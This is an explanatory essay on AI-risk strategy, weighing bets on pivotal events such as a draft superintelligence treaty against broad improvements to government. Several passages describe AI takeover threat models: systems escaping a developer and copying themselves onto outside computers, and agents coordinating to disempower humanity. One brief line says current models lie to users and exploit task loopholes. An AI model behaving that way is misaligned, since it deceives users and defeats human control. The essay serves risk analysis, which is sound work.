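# Pivotal events and narrow interventions as strategies for reducing AI risk

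## What it means to stake AI safety on a few decisive events

Many AI researchers, and several heads of AI companies, think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad, but they disagree about where to direct efforts to prevent it. Some plans concentrate on a few events, such as the day the first developer has a very capable system, an international negotiation, an accident that frightens governments, or a short period in which AI systems take over AI research. Supporters of these plans think such events will determine most of the risk. Others would spread effort over many general improvements, because they doubt that anyone can identify the decisive moment in advance. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) put this choice to an audience in Oxford's effective altruism circles in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, asking whether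 it is better to work on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's capacity to deal with whatever challenges come.

One detailed plan of the concentrated sort is a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban AI training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, by the figures the researchers cite. States would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored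 facility. Nobody is negotiating the treaty, and the researchers concede that the political will for it does not exist. They wrote it because leaders may one day want such an agreement quickly.

The plan assumes that governments will negotiate limits on training, that they will do so while limits can still work, and that a treaty text drafted in advance will affect what leaders sign. The signs in late 2026 were mixed. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But in November President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any global regulation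 that could restrain superintelligence and will not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A dialogue about incidents falls short of a negotiation over limits, and someone who spends a career on treaty text may be preparing for negotiations that never happen.

The contrasting plan is to improve government in general, without a treaty and with hardly any need to mention AI. Its supporters would train civil servants in forecasting, give legislatures better technical advice and make agencies quicker to notice their own mistakes. They reason that a government that handles epidemics and banking crises well will probably handle AI better too. They don't have to guess which event matters, but they must assume that general competence carries over to a problem quite unlike earlier ones, and that it grows fast enough to make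 a difference before very capable AI arrives. They must also assume that governments will use this competence well, because it also makes a state better at racing its rivals.

### The terms

Each plan rests on a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an action should lead to its intended result. Here that result is a lower chance of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes loss of potential because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, extinction alone leaves out outcomes that worry analysts of these risks at least as much, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on loss of value, either actual or expected.

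Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, but people use both terms inconsistently. The Institute for Law & AI's review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Scher and colleagues define AGI more strictly than many do, as AI at human level in all cognitive domains, and superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Trump said in the Shenzhen speech that Americans had just invented superintelligence. A plan tied to the arrival of AGI or superintelligence is likely to face a dispute about whether the technology has arrived.

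Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will achieve this in time. Training sets up to trillions of numerical weights, and no engineer can adjust those by hand to give a system a particular goal. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it may be fast or slow. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A takeoff of months would leave few chances to act, which is much of the appeal of planning around decisive events.

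### Paths and steps

Arguments about whether to concentrate or spread out effort often confuse two properties of an intervention. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, distinguishes the number of causal paths between an action and its result from the number of causal steps. An intervention is narrow if it works through few paths and broad if it works through many. It is direct if it takes few steps and indirect if it takes many. The entry's examples are extreme: promoting peace involves many paths and many steps, while handing out bed nets saves lives through one path in about three steps. Paths and steps rise together in these examples, but AI interventions come in all four combinations.

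| | Direct: few steps | Indirect: many steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow: few paths** | A developer tests a finished model for one dangerous flaw and cancels the release if it finds it | Researchers draft a treaty for leaders to take up in some future crisis |
| **Broad: many paths** | A developer secures its computers against intruders | A government trains its officials to forecast better and correct mistakes sooner |

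The security example fits here, despite seeming narrow and technical, because the same protections directly hinder a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang and an AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine high-level views of how the world might safely make the transition to powerful AI. They found that better security at AI developers was desirable under almost all of them, while a larger American lead over China looked less valuable under the views that aim to preserve an international balance of power.

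The treaty draft is the fragile case, because it has one path and that path is long. Officials must hear of the draft, a crisis must make leaders want a deal, the United States and China must negotiate, the text must survive in usable form, other states must join, and inspectors must be able to catch cheats. If each of those six steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. The 80% is invented, and another analyst could slice the chain into four steps or ten. A long single chain is still a weak thing unless its links are very strong. (Whether many paths make up for the thinner effort on each is a dispute of its own.)

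A narrow intervention does not have to depend on a decisive event. For example, an engineer could design a tamper-resistant mechanism that shows inspectors whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. The mechanism works in only one way, by letting regulators verify what a data centre is doing, but it is useful whenever they adopt it and becomes more useful as more chips carry it.

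Conversely, people can prepare for one particular event by broad means. Someone who expects an American-Chinese negotiation over AI might teach machine learning to diplomats, or work on relations between the two countries in another field. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the two sides may want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, partly because results there can build mutual trust. That trust might last until harder talks, such as those over AI, and it would help with many other things even if those talks never happened.

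### Pivotal events and decisive interventions

A pivotal event is an event, planned or not, whose outcome greatly changes the chance of existential catastrophe. The alignment researchers who coined the term used it for both good and bad events. By late 2021, according to a reference page on the forum LessWrong, they had switched to "pivotal act" for the good ones, "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones and "astronomically significant event" for both. The older, wider sense is still useful for something like a treaty conference, since nobody knows beforehand whether its outcome will be good or bad.

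The LessWrong page uses a card analogy to show how large an effect must be to count as pivotal. Someone deals cards from a deck until an ace turns up, and the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. There is no exact line between the two, but the distinction matters in practice because almost any project can claim some influence on the fate of the world. A researcher who studies unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an arms race. Each link is plausible, but the strict definition excludes the study because it is only one small input among a great many into world growth.

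If the bad outcome is extinction, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A definition strict enough to exclude such a gain is a poor guide to what is worth doing. The defence on the LessWrong page is that nobody has solid numbers for what each project adds, so a rough qualitative filter has to do. That is a fair point, and the filter does stop people from inflating the importance of their work, but it doesn't show that spending a career on a one-point gain is a mistake.

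AI safety writers also use a weaker notion, the decisive intervention, which is a series of actions that averts one particular existential catastrophe. Suppose a company builds a very capable system, runs its safety checks, honestly concludes that the system is safe enough, and releases it slowly and under monitoring. The checks missed something, and the release sets off a chain of events that will end in existential catastrophe unless someone stops it. Stopping it would be a decisive intervention, but it need not end the danger from AI, because another company may make the same mistake six months later and another intervention would then be needed.

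To find candidates, it helps to imagine that the catastrophe was averted and ask what made the difference. The technology may have been safer because researchers had found a cheap safety technique and the company adopted it. Different people may have decided whether to release the system, or the decision-makers may have answered to a regulator who could block the release. Or the company may have released the system without catastrophe because other firms had already fixed the software flaws it would have exploited. Starting from a project's first steps is less informative because nearly all projects begin with reading, talking to experts and recruiting.

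The treaty plan looks less ambitious by this standard. An agreement that collapses after a year does not make the world safe, but it may still be decisive if engineers used that year to find the flaw.

### Four conditions

A plan built around a decisive event depends on four assumptions, whether it aims to transform the situation or only to avert one catastrophe. These assumptions are tested in the later sections.

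1. The outcome hangs on the event.
2. People can foresee the event well enough to prepare for it.
3. Someone can be in a position to change it.
4. The change lasts.

The benefit of preparing for a pivotal event is the product of several factors. Let *b* be the chance of existential catastrophe if the event goes badly and *g* the chance if it goes well. Let *f* be the chance that the event arrives in roughly the form people prepared for, *d* the amount by which their preparation raises the chance that it goes well, and *s* the chance that a good result lasts. If the factors are independent, and a good result that doesn't last returns the world to *b*, the preparation lowers the risk by about *f* × *d* × *s* × (*b* − *g*). As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the event goes badly and 10% if it goes well, the event has a 25% chance of coming as foreseen, preparation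 raises the chance of a good result by 10 percentage points, and a good result has a 50% chance of lasting. The preparation then lowers the risk by a quarter of one percentage point. That is a large benefit in absolute terms but small beside the 20 points at stake in the event. People can easily focus on the 20 points and overlook the other factors, any one of which can bring the product close to zero.

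Scher and colleagues take a strict view of the first condition. They estimate that an American pause alone would give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would give perhaps a couple of years. In their view, the outcome depends on an agreement that reaches every country. If catastrophe came through many smaller harms that built up over decades, it might not depend on any single agreement.

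Decisive events are hard to foresee even when they have a date. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. Diplomats knew the subject, the forum and the parties, which is more than anyone knows about a superintelligence treaty. At their conference in Geneva in November, they agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, Guterres asked states to set up a framework for AI risks in general by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Preparation can still be useful after a delay, but prepared texts become outdated. Scher and colleagues expect that, by the time any agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will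 make a model trained at their 10^24 ceiling more capable, potentially much more so.

The Geneva talks also bear on the third condition. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. Campaigners said that most countries supported work toward a treaty, and they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The seven had foreseen the event, attended it and brought a text, but they still failed. The MIRI draft would depend even more on the great powers, since the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council. The draft needs someone in Washington or Beijing who will bring it to the negotiations.

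Treaties have a mixed record of being designed to last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier agreements on arms and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. Mostly they specify what happens when a member wants to leave early. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation specifies the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, because members would need time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started to build one. Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that little besides reputation would hold the great powers to the agreement.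 Under these terms, a member that could point to an extraordinary event could be free of the limits four months after giving notice.

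## Comparing a concentrated bet with effort spread over many paths

Anyone choosing between a narrow bet and broad work has to measure both in the same unit, and the obvious one is percentage points of existential risk removed. If any reduction lasts, the earlier formula can be simplified to three factors for a narrow bet:

chance that the event comes in the foreseen form × chance of being in a position to act × reduction achieved

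In an invented example, a small team could either prepare verification plans for an American-Chinese negotiation over AI or train officials to deal with technical emergencies of all kinds. The negotiation has a 30% chance of happening in roughly the form the team expects. If it does, the team has a 20% chance of getting its plans to the negotiators, and the plans would then lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 points. Training officials would lower the risk by 0.5 points in every scenario, so the narrow bet has a slightly larger expected effect.

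If the negotiation has only a 15% chance of happening as foreseen, though, the narrow bet is worth 0.3 points and the broad work is clearly better. The two are equal at 25%. Nobody can tell a 30% chance from a 20% chance for a negotiation that no government has scheduled, so the arithmetic can't settle a choice this close. It is more useful when the options are far apart. A narrow bet worth ten times as much as the broad alternative would still be worth more even if all three of its factors were halved.

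Doubt about the numbers can favour either the concentrated bet or broad work. A team that gives equal weight to 30% and 15% should use the average, 22.5%, which makes the bet worth 0.45 points. A team that gives equal weight to 30% and 45% should use 37.5%, which makes the bet worth 0.75 points, so the two teams should choose differently.

We should be equally suspicious of the figure for broad work. Suppose the 0.5 points are the sum of ten paths worth 0.05 each. If one path fails, the team loses only a tenth of the benefit, which is the attraction of broad work. But all ten may depend on the same assumption, such as that officials who handle emergencies well will use that skill to restrain AI development rather than speed it up. If that assumption is wrong, all ten paths fail and some of them do harm.

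### Leaving steps out and putting too many in

People who favour a narrow plan often overlook how much has to go right. For example, each step that a treaty draft depends on makes the plan easier to picture, but also adds a condition that can fail.

Sceptics are prone to the reverse mistake. They divide a plan into many stages, give each a modest probability and multiply, so five stages at 60% each leave about an 8% chance of success. But if most of the stages depend on the same thing, such as whether leaders are alarmed, a plan that gets through the first stage will probably get through the others too. If the first stage has a 60% chance of success, and each later stage has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has about a 39% chance. Sceptics may also overlook that a stage can succeed in more than one way, or include stages the plan doesn't need.

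The same mistake can make a danger look smaller than it is. *Every point of intervention*, an essay from December 2025, describes a hypothetical disaster that requires five events, each with a 90% chance. Multiplying gives 59%, but the essay warns against concluding that the disaster is only moderately likely, because someone who lists five necessary events has probably not estimated the chance of each one given the others. It then considers how far people could reduce the chance of the disaster. Since all five events have to happen, making any of them less likely helps.

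That is correct, but it doesn't yet show that people should work on all five events. Cutting the probability of each from 90% to 80% would lower the chance of disaster from 59% to 33%. Taking the same 50 points off a single event, from 90% to 40%, would lower it to 26%. So if every point takes the same effort, concentration is better. The case for spreading depends on another observation in the essay, that a necessary event can often come about in several ways, some easy to block and others very hard. For example, several funders might support the same research group, and persuading one of them to stop may be easy while persuading all of them is close to impossible. Spreading is better when the first points off each event take little effort and the later ones take much more.

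### When one point of attack is enough

Whether it is better to concentrate effort also depends on how the paths to catastrophe are structured. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three barriers all fail. There is a 50% chance that a dangerous AI system gets out of its developer's control, a 40% chance that nobody then contains it, and a 50% chance that society cannot recover from the damage. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk, so people can focus on whichever takes the least effort to halve and ignore the others.

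Suppose the 10% comes from three separate routes: 5% from a system that escapes control, 3% from terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, and 2% from a war that AI sets off. (These figures are invented too, and they treat the routes as exclusive so that they add up.) Halving the largest risk leaves a total of 7.5%, and even eliminating it leaves 5%. Broad work that cut the risk from every route by a fifth would leave 8%, nearly as good as halving the largest, and its supporters wouldn't need to know which route was largest. People also disagree about whether AI catastrophe really has one route or several.

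*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) sorts defences against extinction into three layers: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that a global catastrophe doesn't kill everyone. General improvements have the most obvious role in the last layer. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when it faces a threat of extinction. Narrow work can still be the best way to strengthen one layer.

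Halving the first factor halves the risk only if the later factors stay the same, and they may not. In the barrier example, suppose that half the systems that get out of control come from careful developers, who fail to contain them 20% of the time, and half come from reckless developers, who fail 60% of the time. A safety rule that only careful developers obey might keep all of their systems from getting out of control. The first factor would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but the second would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 because only the reckless developers' systems would remain. The risk would be 7.5% rather than 5%.

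*Every point of intervention* treats such connections between failures as clues. If two research groups both refuse to stop, the reason may be that they share a funder or that neither believes the danger is real. This shared cause may be a better target than either group. The advice is sensible, but it leads back towards a concentrated bet, because a common cause of many failures is a single target.

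### The historical argument for broad work

Defenders of broad work often point to history, and the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes three versions of the argument. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people in the future to communicate over long distances as well as possible. Drafting telephone designs would be useless. This reader would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the telephone to people who know how to build one.

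The essayist Brian Tomasik makes the same point about an altruist in 1800, who knew nothing of game theory or most of modern economics and biology. If he had bet on one specific issue for later centuries, he would almost certainly have chosen wrongly, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter. Gwern Branwen, another essayist, describes an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the destruction of humanity and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. Ordinary work or investment would instead have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

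These examples concern gaps of two to five centuries. That timescale suits Beckstead (2013), who argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most, in expectation, is the path of humanity's descendants over millions of years or more. It is less suited to someone who expects very capable AI within a decade. Tomasik doubts only that people can pick a specific focus more than a few decades ahead. The telephone also differs from preventing extinction, because later generations could develop the telephone themselves but would not exist to make up for a failure to prevent extinction.

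Another problem with Branwen's example is that the growth that paid for vaccines also paid for nuclear weapons. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find it unclear whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk on balance. Faster growth might shorten a dangerous period, but it might also bring AGI forward to a time when the leading governments and companies have worse values than they would have later. A broad intervention can therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and its breadth makes this hard to notice.

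According to the EA Forum entry, the philosopher Toby Ord replies to the historical argument that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. Someone in 1500 or 1800 had no comparable target, so the failure of narrow work then is poor evidence about narrow work now. This seems right, but it doesn't show how well anyone can target those risks today.

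His second reply is that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so even people who disagree somewhat about their merits should prefer the narrow ones at present. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend, so a cause with 10,000 times the funding would need to be 10,000 times as important for the next dollar to do equal good there. This is a strong argument for spending the next dollar on narrow interventions, with a large exception for fields that are neglected because nobody knows what to do in them, a problem that money doesn't solve quickly.

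### Szilard and Asilomar

In 2015, Katja Grace examined two early efforts against specific technological dangers. She did so for MIRI, which wanted to know whether it is realistic to prepare for a specific danger long before it arrives.

One was the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear fission from becoming a German weapon. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists Grace's conclusions, with a warning that nobody has separately vetted them. According to that list, Szilárd correctly predicted that nuclear chain reactions could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that it might be critical in the war with Germany. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. According to AI Impacts, a research project, he offered the patent to the British War Office to be kept secret, and the War Office had accepted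 it by 1936. In MIRI's account, it isn't clear whether he meant the patent to hide the technology or to interest the military, but it did neither.

Szilard had more success when he asked physicists to withhold sensitive results. Many results went unpublished, and his example seems to have encouraged others to keep secrets too. Then the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. According to MIRI, its publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, and the secrecy effort largely ended. A plan like this needs every capable laboratory to cooperate, because any one of them can reveal the secret.

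MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. He couldn't have known that, so his decision may have been good even if its effect was small. He and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a government committee on uranium. Few private citizens have been better placed to influence events, yet the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

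The other case is the Asilomar conference of February 1975 on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, traces it to an experiment by Paul Berg's group at Stanford three years earlier. The group had combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from the gut bacterium E. coli. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but dropped the plan when another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. In 1973 a new method made such experiments much easier, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of them. Every laboratory observed it. The conference then ended the moratorium and wrote safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health, the field's main funder in the United States, made a condition of its grants. Companies also followed the guidelines voluntarily.

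The conference coordinated scientists far more successfully than Szilard had. Its organisers were leaders of a small field, three of them won Nobel Prizes, and funders supported them. But the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so the conference probably prevented no harm. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known from the evidence of the time that the dangers were so small.

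Grace also asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. The safety procedures would have helped somewhat, although the bacteria that scientists had weakened for safety were less weak than they believed. She imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would halve the problem if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. A measure that works very well against frequent small harms can therefore do almost nothing to prevent a single large one.

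Grace finds that most of the measures had little value unless the danger was real. The main exception was physical containment, because many scientists had come into the laboratories from other fields with no training in handling microorganisms, and the Asilomar conference forced them to learn. But the worry about recombinant DNA probably drew attention away from natural bioweapons. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's legacy more in the model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule. Whether that model is good for the public is debatable, since many participants wanted to keep outside regulators away.

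Asilomar is a poor test of long-range planning because it dealt with experiments already on the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of dangers more than five years off. Szilard is a better test, and he had excellent foresight but lacked control. But Ord's (2022) report on the development of the atomic bomb cautions against treating that history as a map for another technology. He compares it to a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but can't give the route.

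The American search for dangerous asteroids is a narrow effort with a better result. Thorstad reports in *The scope of longtermism* that the Space Guard Survey has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across since the 1990s, for $70 million. Astronomers could count the remaining objects and check their progress. Thorstad is generally sceptical that long-term effects should decide what people do. He accepts that such effects may have made the survey the best choice open to Congress, but he considers cases like this quite special. AI is different because nobody has a list of the dangerous systems still to come. The survey also only detects asteroids, so its value depends on someone being able to prepare for an impact once astronomers see it coming.

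These cases show how a narrow effort can get one factor right and still achieve little, but none of them shows that broad work would have done better.

### How many interventions matter

Longtermism, in the strong form that Greaves and Tarsney discuss, is roughly the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. The usual argument for it starts from a few risks, such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI. Greaves and Tarsney point out that this argument supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct much more effort at those risks. Expansive longtermism is the further view that very many kinds of action greatly improve the far future, that far-future effects should decide nearly all choices, and that this would stay true even if the world spent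 vastly more on improving the far future.

They tentatively take a middle position on how many interventions are worthwhile. Most interventions with a fairly robust case reduce risks from technology, and the main exceptions they find are investing money for future altruists to spend and settling space. But there are many ways to reduce technological risks, some of them indirect. For example, they are convinced by an estimate that bringing every country's health system up to the minimum international standard would save more lives per dollar than handing out bed nets, even if only its effect on extinction risk is counted. More than half of the world's countries initially fell short of that standard.

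Greaves and Tarsney's main doubt about indirect work is close to Ord's. Better education, wiser institutions and peace between great powers also benefit people now, so governments and charities already pursue them, and an extra person may add little. Greaves and Tarsney make exceptions for long-term forecasting and for health systems in poor countries, which still get little attention. A donor who accepts that neglected work should take priority should therefore consider the neglected parts of broad causes as well as narrow causes.

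Greaves and Tarsney also consider what they call the "many levers" argument. Variables such as economic growth, education and norms of tolerance probably each have some effect on the far future, nearly every choice affects at least one of them, and the far future is so large that even tiny effects on it might outweigh everything else. Greaves and Tarsney call this suggestive but inconclusive. The argument helps less than it seems to in choosing between narrow and broad work, because it doesn't establish whether increasing or decreasing each variable would make the far future better.

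Diminishing returns limit how far anyone should concentrate. Greaves and Tarsney use the rule that each doubling of spending buys equal progress, though they concede that the evidence for it is far from conclusive. They assume the world spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its output, on existential risk. The best level of spending is then below 1% of world output if an extra dollar there now does ten times as much good as giving it to people in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much. Reasonable people hold views across that whole range, so the rule alone doesn't determine how much to spend.

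Quickly falling returns to narrow work would suggest doing some of it first and then moving to broad work. Greaves and Tarsney describe a possible world in which, after a fairly modest investment in highly focused work, the best remaining ways to lower the risk are good government, a sound economy and an educated public. They find this somewhat more plausible than a world in which most people work in laboratories devoted to preventing extinction. In the invented example above, a first team on the negotiation might be worth 0.6 points and a second only 0.3, because the first would already have drafted the obvious plans. The second team should do the broad work, worth 0.5, although the narrow bet was the better choice for the first.

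### Refusing a single plan

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, prefers a set of "plays" to a plan. Each play helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even when people neglect the others. He writes that a plan suits situations in which failure is nearly certain by default and several difficult goals must all be met, such as starting a company. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, because he sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field devoted to preventing one hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

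| Play | Modest success | Large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Better training feedback is enough to align the first roughly human-level systems | Someone finds a cheap method that still works on far more capable systems |
| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt an imperfect voluntary standard and move more carefully | Governments turn the standard into law, and the United States enforces it abroad |
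| A careful AI company | It funds safety work and sets practices that rivals copy | It gains a lead of several months and uses its AI systems for safety research |
| Information security | A few skilled people make it hard for a state to steal a powerful system | Karnofsky sees little chance of this, short of an environment secure enough to hold misaligned AI |

The playbook is mostly a collection of narrow efforts, but Karnofsky rejects depending on any one of them. His case rests on the default chance of success, as he more or less says himself. Suppose instead that survival needs three separate achievements, each with a 10% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.1%, and even a great success that raised one of the three to 50% would raise the chance of survival to only 0.5%. People who see the situation this way will regard Karnofsky's separate plays as a slow way to fail, and they have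 good reason to want a plan that covers all three achievements.

*Every point of intervention* assumes that AGI will kill everyone by default but still rejects relying on a single plan. It compares its approach to a full-court press in basketball, which tires the defenders and leaves fewer of them near their own basket but gives the other team more chances to lose the ball. One example is a person trying to interest the French government in the risk while most policy experts focus only on Washington and Beijing. The essay rates this work highly, partly because so few others do it.

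The essay admits that its outlook gives little help with setting priorities, and its own list of interventions shows the difficulty. The list includes international treaties, brain preservation, and genetic methods for producing more very intelligent people. The last two could reduce AI risk only through long chains of events, and an unusual idea isn't good just because nobody else has tried it. The essay's better point is that a field may put too much into its favourite interventions even when each person's choice looks reasonable. Each researcher or funder has to specialise, and they tend to think their own specialty is especially important and to copy one another's priorities.

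A field that spreads its effort also has to check that its members aren't working against one another. Karnofsky's playbook includes helping a careful company stay competitive at building AI. He calls this the trickiest play, with the greatest potential for harm, and discloses that his wife is president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Every point of intervention* lists contributing money, talent or social support to AGI research among the plans that actively hurt. If that paper is right, a donor who supports both a careful AI company and a campaign to stop AGI research is funding two efforts that partly cancel out.

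## Whether AI catastrophe would turn on a single moment

A plan built around one event is of little use if catastrophe can happen without that event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and such plans fit one much better than the other.

Under the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligence comes from "abrupt large-scale events" that would kill everyone or cause an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

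Kasirzadeh defends the accumulative hypothesis as a neglected possibility and cites Ord for the conventional view. In 2020 Ord defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes a combination of events that is bad only in total. He describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed". This definition doesn't specify how we would reach that point, so someone could accept it and still think that decades of small losses would cause most of the damage. Ord himself describes climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up.

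### The case for a single moment

The argument for a decisive moment has three premises: takeoff is fast, the leading system gains overwhelming power, and alignment has to work the first time such a system exists.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Such rapid progress would turn a small lead into a large one. A company six months ahead of its rival today has a somewhat better model. If an intelligence explosion packed ten years of progress into one, the same six months would amount to five years of progress at today's pace, and the rival's systems might be useless as a check on the leader's.

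An AI system has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when, roughly, it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to destroy humanity. He assumed that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so. That assumption needs a separate argument, because a very intelligent system could still lack factories, allies or time.

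Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, adds that alignment must work on the first critical try because a failure, unlike most in engineering, would leave nobody to learn from it. If all three premises hold, the outcome depends on the first system with a decisive strategic advantage, and most of what people do about AI matters only through its effect on that system.

### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, finds the phrase "first critical try" slippery. If a new bottle of water contained deadly poison, someone who sipped from it couldn't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because the chance is tiny. Developers can also learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system in an attempted takeover. And people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as they did when they landed on the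 Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. So a core part of the worry must be that practice on weaker AI systems won't teach developers enough. One possible reason is that the systems will actively work against attempts to discover their motives.

Carlsmith places the critical try at the first point when AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. From then on, people can no longer rely on the systems being too weak to do so and have to rely on the systems' motives. AI systems could reach that point in four ways.

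| Advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to every single agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to coordinate | Harder: rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents that each seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping coordination is not enough |
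| Long-term correlation | Several agents that each seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Only the unilateral advantage matches the usual picture of one decisive system. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from getting it. However, other AI agents would probably do the guarding, and if agents B, C and D are all that restrains agent A, the four of them together may be able to take over. The long-term case hardly has a decisive moment. An agent might escape from a company in one country and copy itself onto outside computers, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later. Neither escape would decide the outcome if people regained full control in between.

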